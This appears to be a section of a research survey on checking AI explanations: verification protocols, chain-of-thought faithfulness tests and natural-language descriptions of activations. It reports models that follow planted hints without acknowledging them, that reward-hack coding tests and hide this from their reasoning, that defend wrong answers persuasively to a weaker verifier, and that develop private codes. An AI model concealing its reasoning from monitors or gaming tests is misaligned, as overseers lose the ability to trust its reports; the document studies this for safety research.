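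The 29 results fit the theory well, but only five are positive cases, and Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. The results of Si and colleagues suggest that the opportunity to check is not enough. Participants who saw both ChatGPT's explanation and the Wikipedia paragraphs spent 2.7 minutes on each claim and still accepted 57% of the wrong verdicts. Those who saw only the paragraphs accepted slightly fewer, 46%, even though the paragraphs did not always contain all the evidence.

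Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. ChatGPT's explanations raised people's accuracy from 59% to 74%. That was below the accuracy of ChatGPT alone, but the improvement helps someone who has no better source.

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. If a path through a maze works, it doesn't matter how the AI found it. They accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging and auditing. Their argument doesn't cover cases where the reasons themselves matter, such as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a judge.

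### Counting only passed checks

Zhang and colleagues turn the idea of verification into a protocol in which nothing counts as evidence except a passed check. A fluent explanation earns nothing by itself. Zhang and Sedoc (2025), in *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, had proposed an earlier version, which assumed an idealised verifier. The new version allows for human mistakes and works as follows:

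1. The user fixes the claim, the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false one (δ), and a maximum number of rounds.
2. In each round, the user asks the model for some detail and checks it. Requests for clarification are allowed but don't count as evidence.
3. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. A passed check increases the evidence value, which starts at 1.
4. The user accepts the claim when the evidence value reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

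The size of the increase depends on two bounds. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the user carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the user does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q),

and each passed check divides the evidence value by q̄. If q is 0.5 and c is 0.9, q̄ is 0.55, so a pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.8 instead of the 2 it would earn from a perfect user.

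Soundness guarantees that the user accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the model writes and however it adapts to the questions. Suppose δ is 5%, so the threshold is 20. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the evidence value by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise reduces it to zero. The value therefore never averages more than its starting value of 1. Since it also can't be negative, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

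The completeness guarantee also requires an honest model. Let aᵢ be the lowest probability that the model gives an adequate reply in round i, and let K be the number of passed checks needed to reach the threshold. If K rounds fit within the limit, the user accepts a true claim with probability at least

a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a conference schedule that a language model claims is free of conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and then checks requirements at random. The random choice deals with a weakness of consultancy, where a dishonest adviser can steer the judge away from the key evidence.

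Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them. Each random check misses the conflict with probability 19/20. The chance that every check misses it is 5.1% after 58 checks and 4.8% after 59, so it takes 59 checks to bring the probability of false acceptance below 5%.

Now suppose the schedule has no conflict, but the organiser wrongly fails a good entry once in 100 checks. The schedule survives all 59 checks with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%. A review that is sound enough would therefore reject nearly half of all good schedules. (If the organiser can also overlook a conflict once in 100 checks, the formula requires 60 checks.)

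With such a short list, the organiser should check every requirement once. If they never overlook a conflict, 20 checks are certain to find any that exists, and a good schedule passes 82% of the time. Allowing some failures also helps, as it did in the game with the balls. Allowing up to two failures in 124 random checks would keep false acceptance just below 5% and accept about 87% of good schedules.

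Zhang and colleagues' own example requires more checks. It has 100 requirements and an organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly, and reaching the threshold takes 332 passed checks. If the organiser spends four fifths of the rounds following up suspicions and the rest on random checks, the number rises to 1,663, because only the random checks have a known chance of finding a conflict.

### Small checks and large ones

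A true claim has to pass every check, so small checks are better than one large check only when they are much easier to carry out and each has a good chance of exposing a false claim. The schedule example doesn't meet the second condition, but checking the product of large matrices (tables of numbers) can meet both.

Suppose a model claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. To test the claim without computing the whole product, the user can pick a random list t of zeros and ones and compare A(Bt) with Ct. If C is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least 1/2.

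Zhang and colleagues compared five of these checks with one full multiplication, giving both reviews the same total effort. They aimed to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

| Review | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The full multiplication would expose any error if the user did it correctly, but the user is assumed to make a mistake 6.2% of the time, which could let a false claim through. The full multiplication therefore misses the first target, while the five small checks meet both. To meet both targets, the user must do each small check correctly about 98.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the full multiplication.

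These reliability figures are assumed rather than measured. The full multiplication also met both targets when Zhang and colleagues halved its assumed mental load. Measuring the real figures would be difficult because the bound on human mistakes has to hold in every situation the model can create. A dishonest model might give accurate records in a form that is easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues point out that a good average success rate among test participants would not rule this out.

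### Simulations without human participants

Zhang and colleagues have not tested the protocol on people. In their simulations, one language model answers a question and a second accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges its weakest point. They used the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer unchanged.

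| Questions | Prover and verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% |

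On the harder questions, the fact that Haiku accepted an answer was no evidence that it was right. Of the answers Haiku accepted, 15% were correct, compared with 19% of all Sonnet's initial answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

They also instructed Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences, and 9% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing. The difference between 6% and 9% could be due to chance. Haiku accepted more of Sonnet's genuine mistakes (15%), perhaps because those are concentrated on harder questions. Roytburg and colleagues found a similar pattern with inserted and natural errors.

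These acceptance rates are not a test of the two guarantees, because the second model chose its own challenges and had no fixed checks or evidence threshold. They also can't show how often a tired or hurried person would misread a schedule.

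## Written reasoning and the measures of its faithfulness

A language model's chain of thought is faithful if it accurately states why the model gave its answer. The judges in the debate and consultancy experiments had to decide only whether an answer was right, so they didn't have to assess faithfulness. Readers can't assess it from the text alone, so researchers alter the input, the chain of thought or the model itself, and check whether the answer changes as it should if the chain of thought were accurate.

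### Highlighted words

The approach is older than chain of thought. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for text classifiers that highlight the words behind a decision. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its chosen label for the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r);
- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r).

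Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.85 with only the highlighted words and 0.30 with those words removed, so sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.60. Both are good results, because a low sufficiency score means that the highlighted words alone nearly reproduce the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score means that the probability falls sharply without them. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, much as insertion tests do for heat maps.

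Both measures are computed only for the label the model chose, so they don't test whether highlights for another label would score as well. Suppose the same review contains the words "the first hour drags", and that the classifier, given only these words, rates the review negative with a probability of 0.85, compared with 0.10 for the full review. The sufficiency score for "negative" is then 0.10 − 0.85 = −0.75, which is better than the score of the highlights for the right label. Comprehensiveness offers some protection, since it can't exceed the label's probability for the full text. But a tester who never tries the other label won't find out how easily the method can support it, which is the gap that Gupta and colleagues exposed with their frog mask.

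The scores also mean little without a baseline. On film reviews, random highlights had a sufficiency of 0.33, where lower is better, compared with 0.09 for LIME. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, random highlights scored 0.005, better than two of the three real methods. DeYoung and colleagues say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how to inflate both scores without improving any explanation. They added a program that recognises whether the input is a full text, only the highlights or only the remainder. Full texts go to the original classifier. The program sets the label's probability to 1 for highlights alone and to 0 for the remainder. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of one method rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the classifier's predictions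 were equally accurate and the highlights were typically the same. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the added program.

Hsia and colleagues changed only an explanation's score, not what it showed, as Slack and colleagues had done earlier using the same weakness. Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, a measure that Jethani and colleagues designed to detect highlights that merely encode the label, and found two simple codes that get the best possible score on it. Such scores are therefore evidence of faithfulness only if nobody has built the model to do well on them.

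### Hints that go unmentioned

The best-known test for chain of thought plants a hint in the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added cues such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the cues, but their reasoning didn't mention them. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models have also written that they saw no hint in a question while using the one it contained.

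Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If it switches to that answer, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether the reasoning acknowledges depending on the hint.

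The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size. The table shows the combined results for the five text-based kinds of hint. The last column gives the results of a second method, which searches for telltale phrases and passes unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
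|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

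The two methods disagree most on hints that cite a professor's belief. A phrase search counts any text that mentions the belief, even if the reasoning then gives other grounds for the answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. The choice of method also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with 68.3% by one method and first with 98.9% by the other.

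Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the difference may come from more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Because an acknowledgement rate depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, comparing rates from different studies is risky.

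Acknowledgement rates also leave out how often a model follows hints. Qwen3.5-27B followed 44.6% of them and Seed-1.6-Flash 22.4%. Multiplying each figure by the share of those cases in which the model didn't acknowledge the hint gives about 14% for both. A user who asked either model a question with a hint in it would run about the same risk of getting an answer changed by an unacknowledged hint, even though the models' acknowledgement rates differ by nearly 30 percentage points.

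Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this gap as suppression, though a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

### When an omission makes an account false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many components at once, so any account of it in a few sentences must leave things out. A chain of thought may omit the hint and still describe steps that led to the answer.

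Researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning failed the hint test in at least 80% of cases. They then applied other tests to the reasoning that had failed. In one, they replaced all of it with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model, so the reasoning had contributed something. In another, they trained the model to forget the content of a single step and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the failed reasoning texts contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

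Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more attempts. For one model, with the professor as the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the single texts were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a user normally sees one text, and the chance that it mentions the hint could still be low. If each text has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will do so with probability 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares marking an answer.

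Their argument about how a hint takes effect is stronger. They found that a hint can change the reasoning without appearing in it, and that the changed reasoning then helps change the answer, so the written reasoning is not just added after the decision is made.

Leaving out a hint makes a written explanation false if the explanation is presented as the reason for the answer and the answer would have been different without the hint, but not if the written steps are presented only as having contributed to the answer. The bank that cited a man's income and savings, when being a man would have been enough, also left out something an auditor needed to know.

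### Altering the reasoning

Another group of tests leaves the question alone and changes the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used four such changes on a model with 175 billion parameters:

- They cut the text off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
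- They reworded the beginning and let the model continue.
- They replaced the text with rows of dots.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's written reasoning, it continued with 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model followed the altered reasoning even though the question still gave 24%.

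The first two changes test whether the model's answer was already fixed before it finished reasoning. The scores below measure how often the answer differs from the original, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted the mistake. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake |
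|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The model could answer most of the science questions without any reasoning, so there was little for the reasoning to improve. On the logic questions, however, the answers depended on the reasoning even though it barely improved accuracy.

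The other two changes test for computation that the text doesn't show. Replacing the words with dots did not raise accuracy, so the model wasn't simply using the extra length to do hidden computation. Rewording the text also made little difference, which is evidence against the model encoding information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure. They point out that an answer can depend on a text that isn't faithful, and that a text written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful.

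In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 newer models. This changed the models' judgment of whether a review was positive or negative 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, but only 0.1% of the time for GPT-5.4. They credit reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks for the high rates. That explanation is partly circular, because Grok-4's developer hasn't disclosed how it was trained, and they classified it as a model without such training based on its behaviour.

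A low score on this test also doesn't show that the model ignored its text. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a set of mathematics problems without reasoning and 96% with it, yet removing a single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The model needed its reasoning but rarely depended on any one sentence. For example, if a text states an intermediate result twice, the model can still use one statement when the other is removed.

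### Measures that disagree

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tried to put these tests on a common footing. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. If the reasoning is faithful, information should reach the answer from the prompt by way of the text and not by a shortcut around it. They derive three requirements:

- Sufficiency: the text determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
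- Completeness: once the text is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
- Necessity: changing the text changes the answer.

Written reasoning that leaves out a hint the model used is incomplete in this sense, which again differs from the meaning of completeness in interactive proofs. A text can also meet one requirement and fail another, as when it contains everything needed to reach the answer but the model took the answer from the prompt.

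One measure of necessity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's answer probabilities with its written reasoning and without it. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.95 with its reasoning. If the probability is 0.90 without the reasoning, the divergence is 0.02. If it is 0.50, the divergence is 0.49, which suggests that the model needed the reasoning much more.

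Jia and colleagues tested their measures on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four language models acting as judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The measures based on uncertainty and on gradients also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The KL measure of necessity wrongly rated DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful, by a statistically significant margin. Jia and colleagues conclude that this measure has some bias. One possible source is that the hint remains in the prompt when the model can't access its written reasoning. A model that openly follows the hint can still find the answer there, so its probabilities barely change.

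This validation gives only weak support to the measures that passed. It compared just two models, so any measure had an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck. It also used the hint test as its standard of comparison, which Zaman and Srivastava dispute.

Another way to compare measures is to train a model to score well on one and check how its scores on the others change. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, did this with three small models and two sets of questions. They generated several reasoning texts per question, scored them by one measure and trained the model towards the best-scoring text. Four of the measures used versions of the changes that Lanham and colleagues had made.

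If those four measured the same thing, training on one should nearly always improve the other three. It did so in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on the other. If the measures were unrelated, about 36 would have improved. Training on inserted mistakes worsened the results for rewording in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that these two measures conflict, because a mistake should change the answer and rewording should not. A model that becomes more sensitive to its text in general will do better on inserted mistakes and worse on rewording.

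Training on the forgetting test gave the most consistent results, with improvements on other measures in 47 of 55 cases. But Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures is valid, because there is no gold standard for a model's real reasoning. Some of the gains also came only from reasoning that agreed better with the model's answer. For example, one model picked a spa trip as a good way to improve health, even though its written reasoning was that a spa trip might not improve health. After training, its reasoning supported its choice, which makes the text more coherent but doesn't establish that it describes how the model chose.

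### What a reader can tell from the text

All these tests estimate how often an account is untrue or how often the model doesn't use it, but not whether a reader would notice. They therefore supply only one of the numbers needed to work out how likely an accepted account is to be true. They give the share of true accounts but not the soundness error, which is the rate at which the reader accepts untrue ones. Suppose 70% of accounts are true and a reader accepts 90% of those. If the reader also accepts 10% of the untrue ones, 95% of the accepted accounts are true. If the reader accepts 80% of the untrue ones, only 72% are, yet a hint test gives the same result in both cases.

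Readers will probably be bad at spotting misleading explanations. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. Sun and colleagues ran no study with people, partly because they share Jacovi and Goldberg's doubts about using readers' ratings to measure faithfulness. To measure soundness, however, researchers could use planted hints to identify misleading explanations, show them to readers without the hints, and count how many the readers believe.

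Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, came closer to testing a reader, although their readers were language models. They asked whether the text of a reasoning step reveals how much the step mattered. To measure its actual importance, they restarted the model 50 times just before the step and 50 times just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer. If V is the probability before the step and Q the probability after it, the importance is

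A = Q − V.

In a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of a certain point. The remarks look similar, but only the second had an effect. It led the model to a wrong sign and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to about 94%, an importance of 0.42.

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it shifted the probability by more than 0.1. In the main test, on mathematics problems, only about 2% of steps met this condition. They asked four language models to find these steps, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task did better, but mostly when the final answer was wrong. The table shows how many of the steps that the trained models ranked in the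 top 0.5% were consequential.

| Final answer | Consequential among the top-ranked steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | about 61% |
| Correct | 8–16% | 72% |

When the answer was wrong, the consequential step was often the one in which the model stated it, so the trained models may have succeeded partly by picking that step. In correct solutions, they mostly missed the steps that had turned a failing attempt into a successful one.

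This measure has limits too. A logically necessary step can still have an importance of zero, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. A high probability of the final answer from the start means that the model usually reaches that answer somehow, not that it could do so without reasoning. The main tests also used reasoning from a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

Even so, the results show a weakness in the hint test, which a text can pass by mentioning the hint in a step that had no effect on the answer. Du and colleagues gave the same small model 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its reasoning texts contained at least one consequential step. With a hint, only 15% did, because the hint usually settled the answer before the reasoning began.

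### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

Some researchers reply that written reasoning can be useful without being a faithful account, an argument Young attributes to Baker and colleagues (2025). Someone monitoring a model for misconduct can use the text if misconduct often leaves traces in it, even if the text doesn't mirror the computation.

How much monitoring a model's reasoning helps depends on how often the reasoning mentions the information behind an answer. Suppose 10% of a model's answers rest on information it should not have used, and its reasoning mentions this 79% of the time, roughly the rate Young found for hints from unauthorised access. If reviewers block every answer whose reasoning mentions it, about 2% of the remaining answers still rest on such information. If the reasoning mentions it only 40% of the time, about 6% do. Monitoring reduces the problem in both cases,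 but reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct doesn't prove that there was none.

Faithfulness also depends on the kind of task. Du and colleagues cite 2025 work, by Emmons and colleagues among others, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model can follow a hint to a multiple-choice answer without writing anything, but it may be unable to carry out a long plan that way. Monitoring should therefore work best for complicated misconduct. The two kinds of hint that involved breaking or gaming the rules also had the highest acknowledgement rates in Young's study.

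*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) rates reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). A text can score 4 on both even if the model never used it, because the ratings depend only on whether a person could follow the text and reach the answer from it. They show whether a monitor has reasoning to read, but not whether that reasoning would reveal a hidden influence.

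Training can remove the evidence that monitors look for in a model's written reasoning. Young reports that when Chen, Benton and colleagues used reinforcement learning that led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Jia and colleagues saw the same tendency in models trained to repair faulty code. The models learned to pass the visible tests by listing the expected outputs instead of fixing the program, and after ordinary training they almost never mentioned this in their reasoning.

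Three of the four changes that Jia and colleagues made to the training exposed the trick. In the most stable one, only the reasoning text contributes directly to updates of the model's weights. The reward still depends only on the result, so the method avoids the danger that Kirchner and colleagues saw in rewarding a text for how it reads. The models still cheated, but a monitor could now detect it in their reasoning. The effect carried over to mathematics problems with a kind of hint that had not appeared in training. On these problems, the model was as likely as before to follow a wrong hint, but more likely to mention it.

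These models had at most 12 billion parameters, and nothing in their training rewarded them for deceiving a monitor. In the arithmetic experiments, Jia and colleagues also counted any text that contained the hinted number as a mention, even though a reader might take that number for the result of a calculation.

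## Text descriptions of a model's internal activations

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can find only what the model wrote down. Some researchers therefore try to describe the model's activations in words. Activations are the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes an input, and they can contain information that never appears in the output. But a description of them can be wrong, and a reader can't check it by looking at the numbers.

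### Labels for single neurons

The simplest descriptions are short labels for single neurons, each of which contributes one number to an activation. Suppose a neuron responds to pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not to pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use this example to compare ways of scoring a label:

- Recall is the share of the pictures activating the neuron that fit the label.
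- Precision is the share of the pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron.
- Intersection over union is the number of pictures that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The right label is "pet", but "animal" also gets perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" also get perfect precision. Researchers are measuring recall when they show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits, which is perhaps the most common way to evaluate such labels.

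Oikarinen and colleagues designed two sanity checks based on these failures. The missing labels test makes a correct label too narrow by randomly removing half of the inputs it covers. The extra labels test makes a correct label too broad by adding random inputs until it covers twice as many. A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

Of 18 metrics, only five clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never fell in the extra labels test, and precision fell for only 46% of real neurons in the missing labels test. Accuracy and rank correlation failed both tests. But ordinary correlation failed the extra labels test when half the inputs came from those that activate the neuron most, a shortcut several studies of language models have used.

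Most failures involve neurons that rarely respond. Suppose a neuron responds to 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a label covers those 10 and 10 others. The label's accuracy is 99.9%, although the neuron doesn't respond to half of the inputs the label covers. Intersection over union is only 50%, which reveals the mismatch.

Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing both tests necessary but not sufficient. The tests also cover only which inputs activate a neuron, not how the neuron affects the model's output.

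### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a whole activation, made up of thousands of numbers, in a few short passages. Their system consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model, the one under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation:

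1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one layer and position, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbaliser receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five snippets about it.
3. The reconstructor sees only the snippets and calculates an activation from them.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its result closer to the original, and rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to close results.

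Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, which introduces the method to a general audience, calls this a round trip. Its usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

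Researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, so the descriptions can suggest causes they had not considered. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

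They also tested whether the wording corresponds to something the target model uses. When the model was about to complete a rhyme, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words to refer to a mouse, then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They added the difference between the two to the target model's activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

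### Details that cost nothing

The verbaliser acts as the prover, and the reconstructor takes the place of the verifier. The reconstructor only has to recover the activation from the text, and it never accepts or rejects a claim. The text must therefore contain enough information to recover the activation, but not everything in it has to be true.

Suppose a passage is about a Korean dynasty, and this topic accounts for 80% of the variation in the activation. An explanation that conveys the topic scores 0.80. If the name of a particular king accounts for another 1%, getting it right raises the score only to 0.81. If the activation doesn't contain the name, the verbaliser can name any king without lowering the score, because the reconstructor learns to ignore names. The score therefore penalises leaving out useful information much more reliably than adding false information.

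Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable by training both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalising the verbaliser for drifting from that style. In some early experiments without the summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved.

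They also found that explanations regularly contain false details, which they call confabulations, and that these did not become rarer with training. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to judge individual claims. They recommend looking for themes and for claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring words.

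*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) tested how much the score depends on plausible content by changing the summaries used in the first stage of training. An autoencoder first trained on implausible summaries eventually scored almost as high as a normal one, explaining 68% of the variance compared with 70%. Yet a language model rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, versus 7.6% for the normal one.

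### Flipping one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much a reconstruction depends on each claim in the explanation. The audit used a publicly released autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. A language model replaced each specific claim in turn with a false or different one and left the rest of the text unchanged. If the reconstruction score then fell by more than a set threshold, the claim counted as grounded.

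The score here is a normalised similarity. Let cos be the similarity between the original and the reconstructed activation, and let floor be the average similarity between reconstructions and unrelated activations. Then

normalised score = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor),

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. The explanations averaged 0.84. Yet of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

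These figures are lower bounds, because reconstruction is not very sensitive to single claims. In a control, a related method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, their true share would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. A claim can also be true even if the reconstructor does not use it, so the audit does not show that 98% of the claims were false.

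Changing the whole explanation shows what the score does depend on.

| Change to the explanation | Normalised score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Words in random order | 0.32 |
| Content words hidden | 0.04 |

The reconstructor evidently uses the general meaning. Most of the specific facts could not have helped it, because they were largely missing from the activation. Probes, which are simple decoders trained on the activations, recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general topic.

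The result depends heavily on careful editing. The language model used in the audit made valid edits 99% of the time. Another model that Dingeto tried did so only 68% of the time and often also rewrote the surrounding text, which made about seven times as many claims appear grounded.

### Words that only the partner understands

False wording can also help the reconstruction. To study this, Dingeto trained small models on artificial stories made from a template, so that the true content of every activation was known. Each story's name, place and object came before the point where the activation was recorded. The activity and ending came after it, so the activation could not contain them.

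In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation described her at the market with a mirror, then painting and finding a shell, and it scored 0.94. Changing the false words "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while changing the true word "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The verbaliser and the reconstructor had come to use false words as signals, much as Merlin and Arthur could use the sea to signal a boat. Dingeto calls these signals private codes, and they appeared in all five standard training runs.

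A second reconstructor, trained without any of the verbaliser's outputs, can expose such a code. When Dingeto substituted one, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the parts of the text that carried codes. True claims remained grounded, which would not have happened if the new reconstructor had simply been worse at its task.

There is less evidence of private codes in the autoencoders people use in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing their explanations, translating them into French or reordering the snippets lowered the score only slightly, which is evidence against an extensive code in the choice of words. However, a rewrite that preserves the meaning would also preserve a code like Dingeto's, because an explanation that mentions a market still mentions one after it is paraphrased. To rule out that kind of code, researchers also need to check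 whether the claims are true.

### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto first tried to fix the verbaliser by rewarding it for grounded claims. The reward rose, but an independent audit showed no improvement, because the verbaliser had only rearranged its sentences. Training the target model to make its activations easier to reconstruct was worse, because it erased content that probes could previously read.

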